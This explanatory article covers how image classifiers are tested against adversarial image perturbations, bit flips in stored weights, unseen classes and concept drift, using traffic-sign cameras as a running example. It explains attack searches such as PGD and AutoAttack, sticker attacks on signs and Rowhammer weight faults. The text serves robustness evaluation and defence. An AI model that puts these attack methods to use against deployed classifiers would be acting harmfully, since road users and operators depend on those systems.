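# Testing image classifiers against adversarial attacks, weight faults, new classes and concept drift together

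## Four ways an image classifier can be disturbed

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Phones use one to sort photographs into "dog", "beach" and "receipt", and cars use one to read speed limits. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn a task from labelled examples. Once a classifier is in use, four kinds of disturbance can make its labels wrong: someone may alter the picture, bits may flip in the memory that holds what the network has learned, a picture may show something that is not on the list, or the correct label for a familiar picture may change. Researchers have studied each disturbance at length, but mostly one at a time.

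### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high has 3,072 of them, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. The last layer produces one score per label, and the program returns the label with the highest score. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes the classifier as a function C(x), which maps an image x to one of the labels 1 to L. During training, the network processes many labelled pictures in small batches, and the weights are adjusted slightly after each batch to move the scores towards the right answers. Training does not change L, so a network with 40 outputs cannot give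 a forty-first answer.

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly when no threat is present. Accuracy under threat is the same share measured under a specified threat at a specified strength. If a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and 600 of the same 1,000 after someone has tampered with them, its clean accuracy is 95% and its accuracy under that tampering is 60%.

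A camera that classifies traffic signs is a convenient example because all four threats have already occurred on real roads or in real hardware of the kind that runs such classifiers. These cameras are also common. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found evidence that at least 13 of the 15 leading car brands in the United States have windshield cameras that read signs. A real car has to find the sign in the scene before it can classify it, but for simplicity we assume that this step has worked and the classifier receives a neat picture of one sign.

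### Someone alters the image

An adversarial attack is a small change to an image, chosen by search, that makes the classifier give a wrong label. The search distinguishes an attack from dirt or bad light, so this threat always involves an adversary. The attack doesn't change the classifier's weights. An edit to an image file affects only that image, but a sticker on a road sign appears in every passing car's photos until somebody removes it.

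Researchers have studied sticker attacks for years. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) described patches that follow the edge of a sign, where they attract less attention, and tested printed copies from several distances and angles.

It is less clear how much this matters for cars on sale. Wang and colleagues tried published sticker attacks on four commercial car models, in 30 combinations of sign, attack method, vehicle and the substitute network on which they had designed the sticker. In 28 combinations the sticker had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers, although the attacks that did work were highly reliable. They trace part of the gap to a memory function that stores a recognised sign until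 the car has driven past it. A sticker meant to hide the sign therefore has to work at every moment when the camera might otherwise detect the sign. These results apply to the whole car, and the classifier inside may still be as easy to fool as the earlier papers reported.

### Bits flip in the weights

The network's weights are stored in memory as 0s and 1s. A bit flip turns a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, and from then on the network multiplies by a slightly or wildly wrong number, even though the image is unchanged. Radiation and electromagnetic interference flip bits by accident. An attacker can also flip them on purpose with Rowhammer, a technique that reads one row of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from cells in adjacent rows.

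The damage from a flip depends heavily on which bit it changes. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most neural networks. They produced eight flips on an NVIDIA A6000. A single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of five well-known classifiers by 56% to 80%, because it hit the bit that most affects the size of a weight. However, the attacker must run programs on the same processor as the victim, with the memory's error correction switched off. *BitFlipScope* (2025), a paper on language models, cites an earlier experiment on 11 network designs in which 2 to 24 well-chosen flips ruined a model. MobileNetV2, a compact design for phones, lost more than 75% of its accuracy after two flips, while ResNet, a larger design, needed more than 20.

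Many flips do no visible harm. Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023) call a fault that causes no error a "sleeping fault" in *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of all these disturbances. They also distinguish transient faults, which pass, from permanent ones, which come from physical damage. If a stray particle causes a transient fault by flipping a bit in the sign camera's memory, every sign the camera sees afterwards goes through the corrupted weight until someone reloads the weights from a clean copy. If a memory cell is permanently stuck at 1, the reloaded copy can go wrong in the same place.

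### A new class arrives

Spain's new catalogue of traffic signs came into force on 1 July 2025. *El Gobierno aprueba la actualización del catálogo oficial de señales de tráfico* (2025), a press release from the national traffic authority (DGT), lists signs for new modes of transport, redrawn pictograms and the removal of disused signs. According to Majorca Daily Bulletin (2026), the old catalogue had not changed since 2003, while scooters and hoverboards spread without specific provisions in the traffic code. One of the signs then added is R-118.

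In class addition, images arrive from a class that the classifier has never learned. A camera whose training ended in 2024 has no label for R-118, so it will return one of its old labels, possibly with a high score. Class addition needs no adversary and is, for practical purposes, permanent. The classifier should first reject the image as unknown and later, when someone has collected and labelled examples, learn the new class without losing the old ones. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) covers the first stage, which researchers call open-set recognition: classifying images from known classes and identifying those that belong to none of them.

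### The right label changes

Poland's new sign rules, which took effect on 19 February 2026, include a clear example of concept drift. According to Gazeta Prawna's *Nowe znaki drogowe już obowiązują*, the green board that announces a junction on ordinary roads, without a junction number, used to have the code E-20a and now falls under E-20. E-20a is now the code for a different sign, which shows the number of a junction on a motorway or expressway. A classifier that returns official codes would have been right to label the green board E-20a in January but wrong to do so in March, even if the picture and the classifier's weights had not changed.

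Concept drift is a change in the data over time. The Polish board is an example of "real" drift, in which the correct label for a given image changes. Whether real drift occurs depends partly on how the operator wrote the list of labels. If the labels had been descriptions such as "green junction board", the new regulation would not have changed the correct label.

In "virtual" drift, the labels stay the same and only the mix of images changes. *Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System* (2024) lists light, weather, season and the camera as causes of this drift for traffic signs. Spain's redrawn pictograms are also an example, because the signs look different but mean the same thing. The photographed object can also change by itself and change back, as *Concept Drift and Long-Tailed Distribution in Fine-Grained Visual Categorization* (2023)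 points out. Snow on the signs goes away and returns the next winter, while a new code stays until the next regulation, so the duration of drift varies more than that of the other threats.

Drift can occur without an adversary, but Moskalenko and colleagues warn that an attacker can imitate it by feeding false data to a classifier that keeps learning. Their review groups disturbances into attacks, faults and drift, and counts new classes as a subtype of drift. Separating new classes from drift is useful in practice because a new class adds a label and requires an extra output, while real drift can move images from one label to another without changing the list of labels. The two can easily occur together. Ciepielewski reports in *Nowe znaki na polskich drogach. Zmiany weszły w życie* that the Polish regulation that moved E-20a also added two signs, F-23 and F-24, and that the old signs remain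 valid for up to ten years. For most of that time, cameras in Poland will record both old and new signs.

### Holding, noticing, recovering

Once a disturbance has begun, a test can measure how much accuracy the classifier keeps (its accuracy under threat), whether the system detects the problem, and how quickly further training restores accuracy. Recovery speed can be measured in recovery steps, the number of training batches the classifier needs to regain a stated share of its earlier accuracy.

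Weight faults can be hard to notice. Ordinary software often fails with a crash or an error message, but machine learning systems tend to fail silently, as MLSysBook's textbook chapter *Robust AI* stresses. The sign camera with a corrupted weight still returns a label for every sign, on time and in the usual format. Nobody will reload the weights until someone detects the fault, so detection can help more against this threat than any amount of retraining.

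"Robustness" often means only the first ability, holding accuracy, while "resilience" means all three. Moskalenko and colleagues add two more: graceful degradation, which for the camera might mean answering "some speed limit" when it cannot read the number, and improvement as a result of the disturbance. They also rightly complain that usage is loose. Some of the papers they reviewed use "resilience" for robustness to attacks, and others use it for robustness to faults. Work on adaptation to drift has compared only recovery speed. Studies that measure more than one of these properties together are very rare. The two words have merged so far that the MLSysBook chapter defines "Resilient AI" under the heading of robust AI. It is safer to judge an experiment by what it measured than by the word in its title.

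The three abilities are not equally useful against every threat. Against a sticker, the operator wants the classifier to hold its accuracy. Under real drift, the correct answers change, so a classifier that keeps its old ones is wrong and only relearning helps. A new class has no earlier accuracy to hold, but accuracy on the old classes can fall while the classifier learns the new one.

### Threat models and test images

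Saying that a classifier "withstands attacks" means little until someone specifies the attacks. A threat model defines what may change, by how much, and what the adversary knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge, as does *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023).

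The goal of an attacker targeting a stop sign may be any wrong label or a particular one, such as "speed limit 80". The attacker's capabilities include a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to the image. An altered image x′ must satisfy D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures its distance from the original image x. One common choice of D is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the network and all its weights, to black-box, where the attacker knows nothing about the network's inner workings and can at most send it images and see its outputs.

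Threats without an adversary need the same kind of statement, but without the part about knowledge. For accidental bit flips, the statement mainly gives the bit error rate, which is the probability that any given stored bit flips. For class addition, it gives the number of new classes and the number of labelled examples. For drift, it gives how many labels change and how suddenly.

A disturbance chosen by an adversary can do much more damage than a random one. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but a deliberate search may find one quickly. For the same reason, a classifier that survives random bit flips may fail after a few chosen ones.

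A threat model also determines what a score does not measure. Carlini and colleagues give bit flips in the weights as an example of what an unconstrained attacker could do, and place them outside the scope of defences against altered images. This is sensible, since no defence can be tested against everything, but a high score under such a threat model does not measure how well the classifier withstands faults in its weights. Scores from different threat models cannot be ranked against each other either. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, makes this point about attack success rates, which it regards as meaningful only under a defined threat model.

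Most experiments on these threats use public image collections instead of road scenes. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as "airplane" and "frog". CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, in 100 classes. The version of ImageNet that most papers use has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The first three are used often because they take little computing power. Their images are much smaller and tidier than those a car camera records, so a result on MNIST, for example, is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform on the road.

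Carlini and colleagues argue that a classifier that fails against small, strictly bounded pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too, but that success against the bounded changes does not imply success against realistic ones. Someone buying a sign camera has even less basis for inferring from a good score against one kind of threat how the camera will handle the other three. Training the camera to ignore stickers changes its weights, which might make it more or less tolerant of a flipped bit. The change might also make R-118 easier or harder to learn.

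## Testing against adversarial attacks

To test a classifier against adversarial attacks, the tester attacks each test image by searching for a change within the perturbation budget that makes the classifier mislabel it. The image counts as correct only if the search fails. The accuracy under threat therefore depends on the budget and the quality of the search as well as on the classifier, and most problems with these tests come from the search.

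### The attacker's problem

Trying changes at random would take far too long, so the attacker needs a way to measure progress before the label flips. The usual measure is the loss, the number that training reduces. It is close to zero when the network scores the correct label far above the others, and it rises as a wrong label catches up. For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the change r that solves

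maximise L(f(x + r), y), subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε,

where f is the network, L the loss, ‖r‖ the size of the change and ε the budget.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define the adversarial error rate as the share of images for which at least one allowed change produces a wrong label. An adversarial test is meant to estimate this rate. Subtracting the rate from 100% gives the true accuracy under attack.

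### Norms and budgets

Researchers measure the size of a change with a norm, and the size depends on which norm they use. They usually rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so a budget of 8/255 equals eight brightness levels.

A simple classifier shows how much the choice matters. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image by a weight of 0.01, adds the products and subtracts a fixed number to get a score. It labels the image "stop sign" if the score is positive. The attacker wants to lower the score as far as the budget allows.

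| Norm | What it measures | Example budget | Largest shift in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ ("L-infinity") | The largest change to any single value | 8/255 | 0.96 |
| L2 | The square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| L1 | The sum of the absolute changes | 2000/255 | 0.08 |
| L0 | The number of values changed | 10 values | 0.10 |

Under the L∞ budget, the attacker lowers every value by 8/255, which shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. Under the L2 budget, the best plan is again to lower every value equally, but each can now fall by only 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009, or a little over two brightness levels. The score moves by 0.5 × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.28. An image with a score of 0.6 would keep its label under the L2 attack and lose it under the L∞ attack, even though 0.5 looks like a much bigger budget than 8/255. (The sums assume that no pixel is already too dark to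 lower.)

A sticker on a road sign changes a small share of the pixels by a lot, so it is closer to an L0 attack than to an L∞ attack. But most published scores use L∞ or L2.

### Projected gradient descent

For the simple classifier, a formula gives the worst change. A real network has no such formula, so testers approximate the answer, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). It works as follows:

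1. Add a small random change to the image, within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per pixel value, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that value went up slightly.
3. Move the image a short step in the direction that raises the loss fastest under the chosen norm. For L∞, every value moves by the same amount, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. For L2, each value moves in proportion to its gradient.
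4. If the total change now exceeds the budget, trim it back. This is the "projection". For L∞, the tester cuts each excessive change to ε. For L2, the whole change shrinks by one factor. Any value outside 0–1 also goes back to the nearest limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then perhaps start again from another random change.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step instead of repeated smaller ones. That step would find the worst L∞ change to the simple classifier. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so more steps usually find more errors. Tramèr and Boneh used 100 steps and 40 random starts per image on MNIST. They found PGD very slow for L1 because the fastest direction under that norm changes only one value per step, so they wrote a variant that changes many values at once.

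### Attacks without the gradient

PGD is a white-box attack because computing the gradient requires the weights. A black-box attacker who sees the scores can still tell which changes work better, which is all an evolution strategy requires. The attacker makes, say, 50 random variants of a starting change, trims them to the budget and sends the altered images to the classifier. The attacker then averages the variants that lowered the correct label's score most and makes 50 new variants around that average. A hundred rounds take 5,000 queries. A refined version, covariance matrix adaptation, also tracks which values changed together in successful variants and draws the next variants accordingly.

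Attacking a classifier is harder when it returns only a label, but *ROBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) describes how quickly such attacks improved. An early one needed about a million queries per image, later ones needed thousands, and two then needed fewer than 1,000. A query limit that would have stopped the early attack may do little against the later ones.

Maho and colleagues compared 16 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured the "half-distortion", the size of change that halves the clean accuracy, instead of using a fixed budget. On average, it was about 20 times larger for the black-box attack than for the white-box attack. The classifiers that best resisted one kind of attack were often among the weaker ones against the other, so a tester can't infer much about one kind from results on the other.

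### Why a measured score is an upper bound

If a search finds alterations that make the classifier mislabel 400 of 1,000 images, those errors are real, but a better search might find more among the remaining 600. Measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true accuracy under attack.

A classifier's accuracy can be much lower under PGD than under FGSM. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 21.11% under FGSM and 0.00% under 20-step PGD. Even PGD with many steps can overestimate robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network scored 51.31% against 50-step PGD but 42.43% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at the same budget.

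Gradient masking can make an attack's search fail on a classifier that isn't robust. The loss is flat or very uneven around the image, so the gradient gives no useful direction even though a harmful change exists within the allowed limit. Tramèr and Boneh traced one case to the first layer of a network they had trained on MNIST images with L∞ changes of up to 0.3. The layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are 0, and changes of that size can't lift them over the threshold, so the network really was robust to L∞ attacks, with 91.4% accuracy.

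An L1 or L2 attacker may change a few pixels by much more than 0.3. But the gradient for a pixel at 0 stays 0 until the pixel's value passes the threshold, so the gradient does not lead PGD to raise it that far. The network scored well against L1 and L2 versions of PGD, but attacks that used only the output label, not the gradient, reduced its accuracy against L2 changes to 11.3%.

### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

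An adaptive attack is one the tester designs for the particular defence being tested. For example, if a defence rounds pixel values before classification, the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so an adaptive attacker can leave that step out when computing the gradient. Carlini and colleagues included adaptive attacks in their 2019 advice on evaluation. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), their advice also includes using several different attacks and checking that each has converged, meaning that further steps no longer lower the accuracy.

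*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, describes a recent failure of this kind. Diffusion-based purification uses an image generator to clean a picture before classification. Its apparent robustness collapsed when researchers computed the gradient correctly through the whole cleaning process and sampled its random steps enough times.

Adaptive attacks take skill to design, and two teams rarely design them the same way. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore scores every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. The first uses the usual loss and accepts any wrong label. The second aims at particular wrong labels and uses a loss based on ratios of score differences, because multiplying all of a network's scores by a large number can flatten the usual loss but leaves these ratios unchanged. The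 third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is the only black-box method. It changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail, so the score reflects the worst of the four results for each image.

Such testing has exposed many weak defences. Talluri reports that AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models and measured lower accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. On RobustBench's list from late 2020, four proposed defences had accuracies of 89% to 94% on unaltered images but 0.00% to 1.35% under AutoAttack.

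AutoAttack is still the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), but the robust accuracy it measures is also only an upper bound. Talluri cites a later attack that found more errors than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. A defence can also block a fixed set of attacks, by accident or design, more easily than attacks the tester adapts to it. RobustBench therefore excludes certain models, such as those with zero gradients. Anyone testing a new defence of that kind still needs an adaptive attack.

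### Certified lower bounds

A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the label a classifier gives an image. For the simple classifier above, the L∞ budget can shift the score by at most 0.96, so an image with a score of 1.2 is certified. The share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and a tester can certify is a lower bound on the true accuracy under attack. If attacks leave 60% of images correctly labelled and certificates cover 45%, the true accuracy is between 45% and 60%.

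Proofs for deep networks are harder because the largest possible shift is hard to compute, and a cautious estimate leaves many safe images without a certificate. One approach is to build the network so that its scores can never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change to the image. *LipShiFT* (2025) applies this to a vision transformer, which processes an image in patches. It also tests the model with AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 36/255 (about 0.14), less than a third of RobustBench's usual 0.5. Another approach, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. A larger majority certifies a larger L2 budget, but the certificate has a small stated chance of being wrong.

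In 2019 Tramèr and Boneh judged certified bounds to be much weaker than the robustness adversarial training appeared to achieve. Certification software can also be wrong. Talluri mentions a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

### Adversarial training and the best scores

In adversarial training, the trainer runs PGD against the current network on each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Each extra PGD step adds computation to every batch, so trainers use few steps. The ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three-step PGD and tested with 100-step PGD and AutoAttack.

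Cutting the training attack to one step is risky. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a network trained with plain FGSM at 8/255 learned to resist only that single-step attack, reaching 84.89% clean accuracy but 0.00% under AutoAttack.

Training against a stronger attack can produce a real gain in robustness but substantially reduce accuracy on clean images. In the comparison by Maho and colleagues, adversarial training raised the white-box half-distortion of ResNet-50, a common network, from 0.10 to 2.56 brightness levels but lowered its clean accuracy from 77.9% to 60.8%.

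*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the highest AutoAttack score in each category as of July 2026 and that model's clean accuracy. The last column is an average over all models in the category, measured against ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

| Images and budget | Best accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy of that model | Average loss of clean accuracy |
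|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 points |

MeanSparse, a method from 2024, holds all four records, and RobustBench listed no newer model when Bunzel made the comparison. Papers outside the leaderboard may report higher scores. The CIFAR-10 record for L∞ was 65.87% in late 2020 and has risen by less than 10 points since. The current record holder mislabels about one picture in four under attack, compared with about one in sixteen when there is no attack.

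In the CIFAR rows, the last column is less certain than the others because Bunzel often used a related network's clean accuracy when none had been published for the exact design. The ImageNet row needed no substitutes, but it can't be compared directly with CIFAR-10 because its budget is smaller. ImageNet scores also usually come from a sample. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit, measures clean accuracy on 50,000 images but AutoAttack accuracy on 5,000. At an accuracy of around 62%, the smaller sample gives a sampling error of about 1.3 points in either direction.

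### Robust to one norm, weak against another

The simple classifier also helps to explain why robustness to one norm may not carry over to another. If it puts all its weight on a single pixel value, with a weight of 0.554 to keep the L2 shift at 0.28, the L∞ attacker can move the score by only 0.02, down from 0.96. The L1 attacker can apply all its changes to that value and move the score by up to 0.55, up from 0.08. Concentrating the weights instead of spreading them therefore makes the classifier more robust to L∞ attacks but less robust to L1 attacks.

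Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data this choice is unavoidable with any classifier. Their artificial data have two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. One feature equals the correct label with a fixed probability, say 95%. Each of the other d features is very noisy, with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1, where η is proportional to 1/√d.

If d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the noisy features add up to 200 on average for class +1, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of their sum gives the right label about 98% of the time. An L∞ attacker who lowers every feature by 2η = 0.04 lowers the sum by 400, to an average of −200, but barely affects the single strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but moves the sum by only 2. By the theorem, every classifier for these data, whether it uses the sum, the strong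 feature or any mixture of the two, has an error rate of at least 50% when averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than a program that always answers "+1".

The proof depends on that distribution and those budgets. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their data are much simpler than real images, so the theorem does not show that a sign camera must face the same trade-off. The trade-off was milder in their experiments. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against L∞ changes of 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy against them, but it classified only 16.4% of images correctly under both the L∞ attack and an L1 attack with a budget of 2000/255. Training on whichever attack raised the loss more for each image raised that share to 61.1%. Without any trade-off it could have reached 66.2%, the accuracy that a network trained only against L1 attacks had on those attacks.

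Results on MNIST were worse, despite the dataset's simplicity. A network trained against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together seemed robust under PGD, but much of this apparent robustness came from gradient masking, and gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to 52%.

Tramèr and Boneh also combined attacks on the same image. They used part of the attack budget to rotate and shift a CIFAR-10 image, then used the rest to add L∞ changes. One network's accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one method per image, but 56.0% under the mixture. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Resistance to each attack separately therefore did not guarantee the same resistance to a mixture.

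Later researchers have found other ways to train networks on several kinds of attack, but Hou and Liu still describe trade-offs between attack types as unavoidable with this approach. Talluri ranks robustness to the worst case over many attacks as the field's largest open gap, based mainly on MultiRobustBench, a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks.

### Training for a range of attack strengths

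Even within one norm, a network trained for one budget may do poorly at another. Hou and Liu trained separate CIFAR-10 networks at L∞ budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the smaller design (ResNet-18) kept 31.29% accuracy when trained at that budget and 7.12% when trained at 1/255. On clean images, the network trained at 1/255 was more accurate, scoring 93.09% compared with 84.07% for the one trained at 8/255.

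Their alternative is a single network that receives the attack strength as an extra input. A small added module uses it to compute factors that rescale the network's internal features. Training picks a random attack strength for each example and gives clean images extra weight. Against 20-step PGD, the ResNet-18 version averaged 74.66% over the five attack strengths, compared with 71.23% for ordinary adversarial training with random attack strengths.

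That result requires telling the network the true attack strength, which a real attacker would have no reason to reveal. With the strength input fixed at 8/255, the average was still 73.14%, but clean accuracy dropped from 93.85% to 87.44%.

Hou and Liu also claim that their network matches or beats the best specialist at every budget and under every attack they tried. Their own AutoAttack results contradict this. At 8/255, the ResNet-18 version scored 25.28%, six points below the specialist's 31.29%, and the larger WideResNet-28-10 version scored 24.47% against 37.51%. Averaged over all five budgets, the larger version reached 66.8%, while a plain network trained only at 4/255 reached 69.9% without any information about the attack. The larger version had scored 46.63% at 8/255 under PGD, so its accuracy was 22 points lower under AutoAttack, compared with a drop of fewer than 8 points for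 the specialist. Gradient masking could explain the difference, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it.

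## Testing against bit flips in the weights

A bit-flip test changes the weights instead of the image, which the attacks in the previous section change. The tester flips bits in a copy of the weights, runs the ordinary test images through the damaged network and counts how many it labels correctly. Some flips are harmless and others ruin the network because of how the memory encodes each weight.

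### How memory stores a weight

Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32), which work like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign s, eight bits give the exponent e, and 23 bits give a fraction m between 0 and 1. The value of the weight is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m).

The weight 0.5 has s = 0, e = 126 and m = 0. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping the top bit of the exponent gives 11111110, which is 254, so the weight becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38.

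Small devices often store weights as 8-bit integers (INT8) to save memory. The network multiplies each integer by a scale to recover the weight, so at a scale of 0.01 the integer 50 stands for 0.50. The top bit of the integer counts as −128 and the other seven count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 50 is 00110010. Flipping the top bit, which acts as the sign, gives 10110010, or −128 + 50 = −78, and the weight changes from 0.50 to −0.78.

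| Format | Bit that flips | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | Top exponent bit | 0.5 | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| FP32 | Second exponent bit | 0.5 | 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| FP32 | Sign bit | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| FP32 | Last fraction bit | 0.5 | 0.50000006 |
| INT8, scale 0.01 | Top (sign) bit | 0.50 | −0.78 |
| INT8, scale 0.01 | Last bit | 0.50 | 0.51 |

At this scale, no single flip can move an INT8 weight by more than 1.28, whereas an FP32 weight of 10^38 swamps every other term in any sum that includes it. The dangerous flips turn a 0 in the exponent into a 1, because the opposite change only shrinks the weight towards zero. Every FP32 weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and nearly all trained weights lie in that range. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (Fuengfusin and Tamukoh, 2024) reports only two exceptions in four standard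 ImageNet networks.

### Flipping one bit at a time

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) flipped bits one at a time in 19 classifiers because they suspected that averages over random errors hid the effect of the worst individual bits. Neural networks once had a reputation for tolerating damage to their weights. In one experiment the paper cites, random errors in 2,600 of a CIFAR-10 network's 2.5 million weights lowered its accuracy by no more than 5%.

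They called a weight vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits cut the network's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. On eight small MNIST networks, they tested every bit of every weight. This would have taken about 942 days on VGG16, an ImageNet network with 138 million weights, so for the ImageNet networks they flipped only the top exponent bit, in random samples of 20,000 weights.

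In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. About half were safe because most networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative sums with zero and so usually cancels the effect of a hugely negative weight. In the remaining network, which used a function that lets negative values through, 99% of the weights were vulnerable. Doubling the width of the layers did not change the share of vulnerable weights.

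A vulnerable weight usually has only one or two harmful bits out of 32, which explains why older results were more reassuring. For VGG16, Hong and colleagues estimate that a flip at a random position has a 1.3% chance of doing serious harm. At that rate, about 53 random flips have a 50% chance of including a harmful one, but an attacker who can choose the bit needs only one flip.

They also simulated Rowhammer attacks on VGG16, using a database of flips recorded from 12 memory modules. The simulated attacker could not choose which bits flipped. On average, 15.6 of 25 runs per module caused serious harm, with a range of 1 to 24 across modules. Only 6 of the 300 runs crashed the program. In the rest, the classifier kept returning labels, right or wrong.

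### A random fault test

For accidental faults, a tester usually wants to know the effect of many flips at a given bit error rate. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a bit error rate p.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for every stored bit, and flip the bit if its number is no greater than p.
3. Run the whole test set through the damaged network and record the accuracy.
4. Restore the weights and repeat with new random numbers.
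5. Report the average accuracy, its spread and the worst result.

If each bit flips with probability p, a network with W weights of b bits each has p × b × W flips on average. A network with 5.5 million 8-bit weights has 44 million bits, so about 440,000 of them flip when p is 1%. Different fault patterns flip nearly the same number of bits, but in mostly different positions.

Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues ran this test on a CIFAR-10 network of that size in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021). They wanted to save energy. Lowering a memory chip's voltage reduces its power use but makes some cells unreliable, and a chip that tolerates a 1% error rate could use about 30% less energy for memory. They drew 50 fault patterns for each error rate and tested the network with each pattern on 9,000 images. When they raised the rate, they kept the same random numbers, so new flips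 were added to the old ones, much as happens in a real chip when its voltage drops.

Small details of the number format had a large effect. With a common method of converting weights to 8-bit integers, the network averaged 75.24% accuracy at a 0.5% bit error rate. It averaged 88.72% when Stutz and colleagues rounded each weight to the nearest integer instead of rounding down, and used unsigned integers over a range fitted to each layer. The standard deviation across patterns of flips fell from 4.7 to 1.5 points. An ordinary accuracy test would give no reason to prefer either version, because without flips they scored 95.64% and 95.68%.

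### Why a few patterns are not enough

Suppose one fault pattern in 1,000 is catastrophic. The chance that a tester sees at least one catastrophe in n random patterns is 1 − 0.999^n. That is about 1% for 10 patterns, 5% for 50 and 63% for 1,000. For a 95% chance, the tester needs about 3,000 patterns.

Average accuracy doesn't help much either. If the catastrophic pattern cuts accuracy from 90% to 10%, it lowers the long-run average by only 0.08 points. But if a manufacturer sells 100,000 sign cameras and each develops its own fault pattern, about 100 of them will be useless.

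Fuengfusin and Tamukoh drew 10 patterns per setting, which is enough to compare averages when the differences are large but gives almost no information about rare failures. Even if 50 patterns produce no catastrophic failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such failures is still nearly 6%. Stutz and colleagues' statistical guarantee covers the average error over patterns, not the worst error.

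The procedure above treats every bit as independent, but faults in a real chip can cluster and hit the top bits of many weights at once. Testing more independent patterns won't account for this, so Stutz and colleagues also used fault maps measured on real chips. Their best network kept 92.42% accuracy at a bit error rate of about 2.75% on a chip whose faults looked random, but had similar accuracy (92.66%) at a rate of only about 1.08% on a chip whose faults lined up in columns.

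Training a network on the fault map of one chip does not make it robust to other fault patterns. Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern of bit flips at a 2.5% rate. It reached 92.59% accuracy on that pattern but 38.41% on random patterns at the same rate.

### Fault-injection tools

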